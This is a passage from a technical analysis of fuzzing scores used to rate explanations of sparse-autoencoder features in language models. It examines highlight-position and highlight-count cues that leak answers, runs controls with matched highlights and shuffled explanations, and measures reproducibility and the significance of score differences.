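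Chen's count rule rejects an item if it has the same number of highlighted tokens as the run's wrong items, and accepts it otherwise. Over 1,001 stored runs for 500 randomly chosen GPT-2 features, its balanced accuracy averaged 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had scored the same items. In one typical run, every correct item had one highlighted token and every wrong item had two, so the rule classified all 25 items correctly.

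This comparison favours the rule, because Chen tells it how many highlighted tokens the wrong items have. A scorer would have to work that out. Chen therefore tried three rules that do without this number:

- Accept an item if it has fewer highlighted tokens than the most heavily highlighted item in the run. This scored 0.905. It works as long as no correct item has more highlighted tokens than the wrong ones, which was true of 875 runs. In the other runs, the rule accepts every wrong item and scores below 0.5.
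- Accept an item if its highlighted tokens form one unbroken stretch. This scored 0.924. It would be the easiest for a scorer to use, because it needs only one item at a time.
- Reject an item if it has the run's most common number of highlighted tokens. This scored only 0.173, because most items in a run are correct.

Chen devised these rules after seeing the count rule's result, so the two successful ones might have suited those particular runs by luck. To check, Chen fixed both rules, registered the test in advance and applied them to 500 further GPT-2 features. Their scores hardly changed:

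| Rule or scorer | GPT-2, first 500 features | GPT-2, 500 held-out features | Gemma 2 2B, 12 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count rule, told the wrong items' number | 0.969 | 0.959 | 0.981 |
| Fewer than the run's largest number | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.837 |
| One unbroken stretch | 0.924 | 0.913 | 0.730 |
| Stored language-model scorers | 0.838 | 0.844 | 0.794 |

The Gemma results are less clear. The count rule beat the stored scorers on 24 of 27 runs when it was given the number. Without the number, the best rule led by 0.044, but the 95% interval runs from −0.13 to 0.17. The unbroken-stretch rule did worse than the scorers, probably because correct items in the long Gemma contexts have about nine highlighted tokens, which are often scattered. Chen searched 21 other SAEs and 3,000 more features for runs to repeat the test on, and found only one.

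### Highlights in fixed positions

The positions of the highlights can also reveal which items are correct. In the stored GPT-2 contexts, the peak is usually on the ninth of 17 tokens, and correct items almost always highlight it. The code chooses the highlights for wrong items at random but resets the random seed each time, so all the wrong items in a run have highlights in the same few positions. These positions rarely include the ninth. A rule that accepts an item if the ninth token is highlighted scored 0.979.

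This rule depends on the seed more than the count rule does. Chen calculates that the rule would have scored 0.880 if the wrong highlights had been in freshly drawn random positions. It would then have beaten the stored scorers on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance.

EleutherAI's current library, delphi, has a separate flaw. In a wrong item with $\ell$ tokens, it always highlights the token at index $\ell-\lfloor \ell/4\rfloor$, along with others whose positions depend on the seed. For a 32-token context, this is index 24, counting from zero. With delphi's default settings, the peak of an activating context can be anywhere, and only 4.3% of correct items have index 24 highlighted. A rule that rejects any item with that token highlighted rejects every wrong item and few correct ones, and scores 0.978. The count rule scores 0.944 on the same items.

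Centring the contexts does not solve the problem. In delphi, centring puts the peak at index 24, so that token is highlighted in correct items as well as wrong ones, and the rule's score falls to 0.491. But the other highlights in the wrong items are still in predictable places, and a rule based on index 31, which Chen chose after seeing the data, scored 0.994.

Chen built these items with a re-implementation of delphi's code, using the default fuzzing design. The result therefore shows what a scorer can infer from the highlights in such items, but not how much of any published delphi score comes from that information. Detection has neither flaw, because its contexts have no highlights.

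### How much the highlights can give away

Chen also proves an upper limit on the score of any rule that uses only the highlights. Let $P_+$ be the distribution of highlight patterns in the correct items and $P_-$ the distribution in the wrong ones. A pattern can be the number of highlighted tokens or the full set of their positions. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any group $A$ of patterns:

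$$\mathrm{TV}=\max_A\,|P_+(A)-P_-(A)|=\tfrac12\sum_k|P_+(k)-P_-(k)|$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no pattern in common. A rule that accepts the patterns in $A$ and rejects the rest has a balanced accuracy of

$$\text{BA}=\tfrac12\big(P_+(A)+1-P_-(A)\big)\le\tfrac12(1+\mathrm{TV})$$

For example, suppose the numbers of highlighted tokens are distributed like this:

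| Highlighted tokens | Correct items | Wrong items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 30% | 0% | 0.3 |
| 3 | 20% | 100% | 0.8 |

The differences add up to 1.6, so the total variation distance is 0.8 and the limit is 0.9. A rule that accepts only items with one or two highlighted tokens reaches this limit. It accepts 80% of the correct items and rejects all the wrong ones, which gives (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.9.

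Within each stored run, all the wrong items have the same number of highlighted tokens. If a share $c$ of the correct items also has that number, a rule that uses only the count can score at most $1-c/2$. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, which account for all but one of the GPT-2 runs, each judged about 10,000 correct items, of which 613 had the same number of highlighted tokens as the wrong items. So $c$ is about 0.061 and the limit is 0.969, which is the score the count rule achieved.

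Even if the code matched the proportion of highlighted tokens, as Neuronpedia describes, the number of highlighted tokens could still reveal which items are correct. Suppose half the correct items have one highlighted token and half have three, while every wrong item has two. Both groups average two, but a rule based on the count would still classify every item correctly.

### Did the scorers use these cues?

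A rule that finds the answers without the explanation doesn't show how a language model reached its verdicts. The stored scorers did worse than the count rule, so they can't have made full use of the count. They also received five unlabelled items at a time and no feedback, which would make it hard to discover that a particular number of highlights meant a wrong item.

Chen looked for signs that the scorers used cues by comparing correct items from the same run. A scorer that relied on the centre token would accept a correct item less often when that token was not highlighted. Gemini accepted the 295 such items 24 percentage points less often than the other correct items, while for Llama the difference was 4 points and could have been chance. In 613 correct items, the number of highlighted tokens was the same as in the wrong items, and neither model accepted these less often.

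Gemini's 24 points may overstate how much it uses the cue, because the texts being compared are different. The centre token is usually not highlighted when the peak is elsewhere in the context, and such items could be harder to judge for other reasons. Chen replies that Llama judged the same items and hardly did worse on them. But when Chen later ran Llama locally on the stored items, it accepted those with an unhighlighted centre 9 points less often, a statistically significant difference. The contrast between the two models is therefore less certain than the stored runs suggest.

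### Scoring again with matched highlights

A more direct test is to remove the cues and see whether the scores fall. Chen did this by giving each wrong item the highlight positions of a correct item from the same run. If a correct item has its eighth and ninth tokens highlighted, for example, a wrong item might have its own eighth and ninth tokens highlighted too. The number and positions of the highlights then no longer show which items are wrong. On the GPT-2 runs, the count rule's score fell from 0.969 to 0.499 and the centre rule's from 0.979 to 0.494.

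Llama 3.1 70B scored every item twice, once with the original highlights and once with the matched ones. Only the highlights in the wrong items changed, while the texts, explanations, batches and random seed stayed the same. Its average score changed by −0.001, with a 95% interval from −0.005 to 0.003, and it rejected about 97% of the wrong items in both versions. If Llama had been rejecting wrong items because of their number of highlights or their unhighlighted centre, removing these cues should have made it accept more of them.

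Llama's scores also ranked the features in nearly the same order in both versions. The rank correlation was 0.95, even though chance variation in the answers would prevent a perfect correlation.

Chen then applied the same method to two SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, one with 131,000 features and one with 16,000. The difference between their average scores from Llama changed by 0.004 (interval −0.007 to 0.015). The published difference is 0.03, so the highlight cues are unlikely to explain much of a gap that size when Llama is the scorer.

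The evidence is less complete for other scorers. Chen could not use Gemini, the model with the larger drop on unhighlighted centres, because its provider had shut it down in June 2026, so he used Gemma 3 27B instead. Gemma 3's average score on the GPT-2 features rose by 0.028 when the cues were removed, because it rejected more of the wrong items. If the cues had been helping it, the score would have fallen. However, this figure covers only 386 of the 500 features because some of Gemma 3's replies were malformed. With Gemma 3 as the scorer, the effect of removing the cues on the gap between the two Gemma 2 SAEs was too uncertain to show whether the cues matter there.

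With matched highlights, Llama still scored about 0.86, while any rule based only on the highlights would score 0.5 on average. Llama must therefore have used the text, the explanation or both, but this result doesn't show which. The wrong highlights are still on random words in unrelated texts, so a scorer might notice that a highlighted "of" looks arbitrary without reading the explanation.

### Shuffled explanations

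Researchers can test whether a score depends on the explanation by swapping in one written for a different feature and scoring the same items again. If the score barely falls, the scorer was getting its answers from something other than the explanation. This control can detect reliance on cues in the text as well as in the highlights, even when nobody knows what the cues are.

In Chen's detection test on 50 GPT-2 features, the commercial model Jev scored 0.803 with the right explanations and 0.504 with shuffled ones. Paulo and colleagues' test of random explanations provides the same control for fuzzing. With Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, the random explanations had a median score close to chance, so at least in that set-up the scorer needed a suitable explanation to do well.

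Heap and colleagues ran a control that supports a similar conclusion. They replaced the vector for every input token with fresh random noise, so the language model had no consistent information about the words. The explainer still wrote explanations for the resulting features, and the software still built fuzzing items. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores were close to chance. Llama 3.1 70B, again the scorer, could have done better if it had been able to answer from the highlights alone. The strength of this evidence depends on which cues the items contained, which nobody has measured.

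A shuffled explanation can fail as a control because a scorer that finds it irrelevant may reject every item. This gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5 even if the wrong items are easy to recognise. The same scorer could still use a cue to decide doubtful cases when the explanation roughly fits. Reporting how many correct and wrong items the scorer accepted would show whether it rejected everything.

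### The same problem in simulation

Simulation has no highlights, but its test data can also reveal where a feature is active. For the stored GPT-2 contexts, Chen predicted full activity on the centre token and none elsewhere. The average correlation with the true activations was 0.73. OpenAI's data for the neurons of GPT-2 XL lists the five most strongly activating texts first. Predicting activity throughout those five texts and nowhere else gave a correlation of 0.23 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4 using the explanations. GPT-4 did not see this order, so the result shows a weakness in the data, not in how GPT-4 got its score.

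Cues like these are a greater risk when a scorer is trained on the data because, unlike an off-the-shelf scorer, it learns which of its answers were right and can improve by learning how the items are built. Chen trained a small text encoder to predict which tokens activate a feature, using stored contexts for 360 features. When given explanations, the encoder reached a correlation of 0.53 on features it had not seen. A version trained without explanations reached 0.44, 83% as much.

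To remove the position cue, Chen cut new 64-token contexts with the peak at a random position. The centre prediction's correlation fell to 0.003. Jev still scored 0.33 with the right explanations and 0.01 with shuffled ones, so a scorer can score well above chance on such data by using the explanation.

Chen also used these contexts for the study's most direct test of whether a cue changes the ranking of features. If the centring of the stored contexts had distorted Jev's ranking, Jev's scores on those contexts should follow the centre prediction's scores more closely than they follow Jev's scores on the new contexts. Instead, they had a rank correlation of 0.73 with Jev's scores on the new contexts and 0.51 with the centre prediction's scores.

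This is weak reassurance, because the test may be unable to detect a distorted ranking. Chen planted a centre cue in real contexts, and the test detected no harm in any of 200 trials with the cue on half the features. The planted cue raised the scores but barely changed their order, so there was little harm to detect. The test also covered only 49 features and one scorer, and it used simulation instead of fuzzing. No one has shown that these cues reverse a published ranking, but the evidence against it is limited to a few cases.

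### Checks to run

Rules that ignore the explanation are the easiest check because they need only the finished items, not a language model. At a minimum, they should cover the number of highlighted tokens, whether those tokens form one stretch, and whether each position is highlighted. With only five wrong items per feature, some rule will often look good by chance, so it is safer to choose the best rule on one set of features and report its score on another, as Chen did.

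The wrong items should use highlight patterns copied from the correct ones. If the two groups are the same size and all contexts are the same length, each pattern can be used once in each group, and any rule based only on the highlight pattern scores exactly 0.5. Active fuzzing needs more care, because a copied pattern might fall on tokens where the feature is active. The software has to find a pattern that covers only inactive tokens, and if it discards many patterns, the two groups may no longer match. Rerunning the rules that don't use the explanation would show whether they still match.

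The last check is to score the same items again with the explanations shuffled between features, which roughly doubles the amount of scoring. A replacement explanation from a similar feature makes a harder control than one from a random feature, because the scorer is less likely to reject every item as irrelevant.

Chen proposes treating a score as evidence about the explanation only if it beats the best rule that doesn't use the explanation, on the same items, and the score with a shuffled explanation does not beat that rule. The stored GPT-2 scores fail the first condition because they reach 0.838, while the best such rule reaches 0.969. A score of 0.838 on those items is therefore not enough, on its own, to show that an explanation is good, although the explanations may still be good and the scorers may have used them.

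## Which comparisons of fuzzing scores hold up

Researchers use fuzzing scores to choose between explanations of one feature, to rank features, and to compare whole SAEs. Paulo and colleagues also suggest using them as a feedback signal for training better explainers. A difference of 0.03 between two SAEs can be good evidence that one scores higher, even when the same difference between two features would be noise, because an average over hundreds of features is much steadier than any single score.

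### SAEs and neurons

Paulo and colleagues scored features from SAEs of different sizes and neurons from the same two models:

| Units scored | Median fuzzing score | Middle half of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.67–0.86 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.63–0.83 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.54–0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.53–0.65 |
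| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE with 262,000 features | 0.81 | 0.71–0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.51–0.62 |

"Top 32" means that only the 32 most active neurons at each token count as active. This makes the neurons about as sparse as the Gemma SAEs, which have roughly 30 to 70 active features per token.

The advantage of SAE features over neurons holds up well. It is 0.14 in Gemma and 0.26 in Llama, while switching to a much weaker scorer lowered the median score by only 0.06. In Gemma, the middle halves of the SAE and neuron scores still overlap. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random feature from the larger Gemma SAE scores higher than a random top-32 neuron about 78% of the time.

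The gap of 0.03 between the two Gemma SAEs is less secure. A random feature from the larger SAE scores higher than one from the smaller only about 56% of the time. The gap is still probably not due to chance, because with 500 features per SAE, the difference between the medians has a standard error of about 0.011. It also hardly changed when Chen removed the highlight cues from the test items.

But the two SAEs differ in how many of their features can be tested. A feature needs 100 activating contexts for the scorer and 40 for the explainer. In the sample of ten million tokens, about 30% of the larger SAE's features were active at most 200 times, compared with around 10% of the smaller one's. If none of these rare features were tested and all of them would have scored badly, the medians over all features would be about 0.68 for the larger SAE and 0.71 for the smaller, which reverses the order.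 This is an extreme case, and rare features might be easy to explain. The published result applies to features active often enough to test.

The table doesn't support a comparison between the Llama and Gemma SAEs, because they differ in size and in the model under study. The test contexts also came from the dataset that Paulo and colleagues used to train the Llama SAEs.

### People and language models as explainers

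Explanations by people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B had median fuzzing scores of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.76. The people explained only 100 features, so their median has a standard error of almost 0.02, and the comparison could miss a difference of 0.03 in either direction between people and the models. Paulo and colleagues also developed their prompt with Llama, and they note that Claude might have done better with a prompt developed for it.

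Simulation scores separated the same explainers more clearly. The human explanations had a median of 0.36, compared with 0.30 for Claude and 0.29 for Llama. The middle half of the human scores ran from 0.32 to 0.39, while both models' ran from 0.28 to 0.32. The human explanations may have scored higher because they described more precisely which tokens activate a feature. Such precision does little to raise a fuzzing score, as the feature for web addresses showed. Equal fuzzing scores are therefore weak evidence that two explainers are equally good.

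Comparing two explanations of one feature is fairer if the scorer judges both on the same items. Large differences, like 0.95 against 0.80 for the "buffer" feature, are then convincing. Picking the best of many explanations is riskier, because chance partly determines which one scores highest. If five explanations are equally good and the errors in their scores are independent, the highest score will be too high by about 0.035 on average with 200 items, and by about 0.13 with the 25 items in Neuronpedia's GPT-2 runs. Scoring the chosen explanation again on new contexts removes this bias.

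### Scoring the same features again

A ranking of features is useful only if a second test would give a similar ranking. Van der Ben and colleagues checked this for fuzzing, detection, simulation and purity. Purity measures whether a feature's strongest activity is limited to the concept in its explanation. They used SAEs for two models, the small Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual model Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 features per experiment. Google's Gemini Flash did all the scoring. It also wrote the explanations, except when an experiment varied the explainer.

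They changed one part of the procedure at a time:

- **Corpus:** general web text from two collections (the Pile and C4), Wikipedia, or computer code.
- **Sample:** five random draws of ten contexts from each feature's 100 strongest, with a new explanation for each draw.
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- **Wording:** the original explanation or one of three paraphrases, tested on the same texts.

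To measure agreement, they used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It compares the variance between features, $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$, with the variance in one feature's scores when the procedure changes, $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

An ICC of 1 means each feature always gets the same score, and an ICC of 0 means the scores carry no stable information about which features are better. Van der Ben and colleagues count values below 0.50 as poor and values of 0.75 or higher as good.

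The ICC depends on how much the features' true scores differ as well as on the size of the errors. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, the ICC is 0.80. If their standard deviation is 0.025, the ICC is only 0.20, although the test is just as precise.

These are the results for fuzzing and detection:

| What changed | Fuzzing, Pythia | Fuzzing, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
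|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Sample | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Explainer | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Fuzzing has a poor ICC in every row, and van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on it alone. With new samples, however, its ICC is the highest of the four measures on both models. The ICCs for simulation and purity are slightly below zero in that case, so their scores for the same feature agree no better than chance.

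A change of corpus can produce a low ICC even if the scoring method is sound, since a feature may have a clear meaning in code and none in Wikipedia. A paraphrase, however, should leave the score unchanged. When GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases instead of Gemini, the ICC for fuzzing on Pythia was 0.33, but the 95% interval ran from −0.16 to 0.68.

### Why fuzzing did so badly

One possibility is that the features' fuzzing scores hardly differed. The average was between 0.51 and 0.57 in every experiment, close to chance. With new samples, the standard deviation across features was only about 0.04 to 0.05. For the larger Gemma SAE, the range of the middle half of Paulo and colleagues' scores implies a standard deviation of about 0.14. For one Pythia feature, the explanation barely changed across the five draws. Its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its fuzzing score was 0.55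 four times and 0.60 once. The fuzzing score was stable, but it does little to distinguish this feature from others that also score 0.55.

A narrow spread of scores can't explain the result for paraphrases, though. In that experiment on Pythia, the standard deviation was almost the same for fuzzing scores (0.09 to 0.11) as for detection scores (0.10 to 0.11), yet the ICC was 0.24 for fuzzing and 0.82 for detection. These figures imply that rewording an explanation typically changed its fuzzing score by about 0.08 and its detection score by less than 0.05.

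The number of items is another possible cause. Van der Ben and colleagues used ten activating and ten random texts per feature for detection, but they give no number for fuzzing. The fuzzing scores in their worked examples move in steps of 0.05, as they would with ten correct and ten wrong items. Many features probably had fewer items than that. On the Pile, 258 of the Pythia features had at least one activating text, but only 143 had ten. Detection can still use ten random texts when a feature has few activating ones. Fuzzing, as they describe it, takes both its correct and its wrong items from activating texts, so a shortage of these affects both halves of the score.

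The scorer may also have been unable to reject wrong highlights in activating texts, as EleutherAI's was in 2024. With ten items of each kind, a scorer that accepted every correct highlight and rejected only 8% of the wrong ones would average 0.54, with a standard deviation of 0.043 from chance alone. In the five Pythia draws, the averages were 0.53 to 0.54 and the standard deviations were 0.043 to 0.054. A scorer that rejected nearly everything would produce the same figures.

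The study is therefore strong evidence against ranking features by active fuzzing with few items and a scorer that performs near chance. It is weaker evidence about default fuzzing with 200 items. Llama's ranking of the features hardly changed when Chen moved the wrong highlights, but the wording and the correct items stayed the same, so this doesn't show how much a paraphrase would change the ranking under default fuzzing. Van der Ben and colleagues also used only one scorer and one layer of each model, and they don't claim their results extend to others.

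### The top ten features

Someone choosing features to steer a model with or inspect by hand may take the ones with the highest scores. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much of the top ten stays the same after each change. They divided the number of features that two top-ten lists share by the number of distinct features across both lists, and compared the result with that for random lists.

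Fuzzing lists from different samples shared only two or three features out of ten, though this overlap was 6.2 times chance on Pythia and 4.5 times chance on Apertus. When the wording changed, two fuzzing lists shared about three features on Pythia and four on Apertus, while two detection lists shared about nine on either model.

Ties make this worse. If scores come in steps of 0.05 and most are close to 0.54, many features will share a score, and how the software orders ties can affect which ones reach the top ten.

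Averaging several draws would help. If one draw has an ICC of $\rho$, the average of $m$ independent draws has an ICC of

$$\rho_m=\frac{m\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Pythia would need about six draws to reach 0.75, and Apertus about sixteen. Each draw comes with its own explanation, so the average over draws measures how easy the feature is to explain and does not validate any one explanation.

### Comparing types of SAE

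Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three types of SAE with everything else fixed. One was a Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries so that a small first group of features has to work on its own. On Pythia, how it compared with a standard SAE depended on the score used. Its average simulation score was well below the standard SAE's (0.60 to 0.76), its detection score was slightly higher (0.68 to 0.66), and its fuzzing score was the same (0.55). The fuzzing tie is the least informative of these results, because a test on which everything scores near chance can't show that two SAEs are equally good.

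They conclude that the choice of procedure matters more than the type of SAE. On Pythia, they attribute 48% of the variance in fuzzing scores to the corpus and 29% to the wording. On Apertus, they attribute 29% to the corpus and 57% to the wording. The type of SAE accounts for about 0% on both.

These percentages describe variation in the scores of individual features, and much of it disappears when the scores are averaged. On Pythia, the average fuzzing score changed by 0.004 between the four wordings and by 0.009 between the five samples. Between corpora it changed by 0.039, more than four times the largest difference between types of SAE. Some noise from wording and sampling is therefore acceptable when comparing averages, but both SAEs have to be tested on the same corpus.

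Fuzzing can detect some faults in an SAE and miss others, so a poor SAE can also get a good average score. Heap and colleagues trained an SAE on Pythia-1B with a very small dictionary and only four active features per token. It reconstructed the model's activations much worse than their usual SAEs, but its interpretability scores were similar. Another SAE, trained on only a million tokens, did lose much of its score in the later layers.

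### Features of models that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues ran a stricter test, using language models with randomised weights. If the score measured what a model has learned, SAEs trained on a random model should score badly. In one version, they replaced all the model's weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each input token, and randomised the rest.

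For the model with 6.9 billion parameters, they list the fuzzing scores of individual features, two from every fourth layer. The 16 features of the trained model average 0.85, and the features of the two randomised versions average 0.87 in both cases. The control with random noise as input averages 0.49. The samples are small, but they are consistent with the overlapping results for 100 features per SAE. These scores are AUROCs, so they should not be compared with Paulo and colleagues' accuracy of 0.76.

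Paulo and colleagues' random baseline, which used a random SAE on a trained language model, scored only 0.55. Heap and colleagues instead trained SAEs on a random language model. A random model still turns the same token into related activations each time, and SAE training can find directions that correspond to particular tokens. Together, the two baselines suggest that high scores require a trained SAE and consistent input, but not a trained language model.

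One feature in a fully randomised model is active on the word "vegetables", has an explanation that names this word, and scores 0.96. Scores like this may mean that fuzzing fails as a measure of interpretability, because it cannot distinguish learned concepts from what was already present in the text. Or fuzzing may correctly measure something more limited, which is whether a feature has a simple description, wherever the feature came from.

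The individual scores mostly support the second reading. In the randomised models, features that were active on a wider variety of tokens tended to score lower. This relation was weaker in the trained model, where some features scored high even though their activity was spread over many different tokens. One would hope to find such features in a trained model, but an average score doesn't reveal them. In the sample of 16, the trained model's features averaged 0.92 in the first half of the layers and 0.79 in the second, where their activity was also spread over more tokens. An SAE with simple token features can therefore have a higher average score than one with more abstract features.

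A few of the published features scored high even though their explanations don't match the examples shown. One feature of a randomised model is active on "unted", as in "undaunted" and "haunted", in every example, but its explanation is about the token "ol", and it scored 0.93. Another is active on "cou", as in "couple", but its explanation is about polite expressions of gratitude, and it scored 0.95. The examples may not represent the texts in the test, or they may belong to different features. But the scorer could also have accepted items because several in the batch had the same odd fragment highlighted. The noise control would not reveal this shortcut, because its features have no recurring token, but scoring these features again with shuffled explanations would.

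Researchers could check whether an SAE has found what the language model learned by training a second SAE on a randomised copy of the model and comparing only the features that are active on many different tokens. If the trained model's SAE has more high-scoring features in that group, the difference can't come from features that respond to a single word.

### When a difference counts

For two SAEs tested in the same way, let $\bar x_1$ and $\bar x_2$ be the average scores, $s_1$ and $s_2$ the standard deviations across features, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ the numbers of features. A difference is worth considering if

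$$|\bar x_1-\bar x_2|>2\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{n_1}+\frac{s_2^2}{n_2}}$$

For two single features, the standard errors of their scores take the place of $s/\sqrt{n}$. With a standard deviation of 0.14 across features and single scores around 0.76, this gives the following minimum differences:

| Comparison | Smallest difference worth considering |
|---|---|
| Two SAEs, 500 features each | 0.02 |
| Two SAEs, 100 features each | 0.04 |
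| Two features, 100 correct and 100 wrong items each | 0.09 |
| Two features, 20 correct and 5 wrong items each | 0.30 |

The thresholds for single features also apply to two explanations of one feature, although shared items will usually make that comparison more precise.

These are minimum values because they account only for chance in which features and items were sampled. Before relying on a difference, researchers should repeat the comparison with new contexts, a second corpus and a second scorer, and check that the difference keeps its direction and is larger than the variation between repeats. For single features, they should also repeat the comparison with paraphrased explanations.

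Comparing scores from different publications requires much more caution. Rerunning the same scorer on the same items has changed an average by 0.05, so a gap of that size between two papers is little evidence of a real difference. If one paper used active fuzzing and the other default fuzzing, or one reports AUROC and the other accuracy, their scores can't show which SAE is better, however large the gap.
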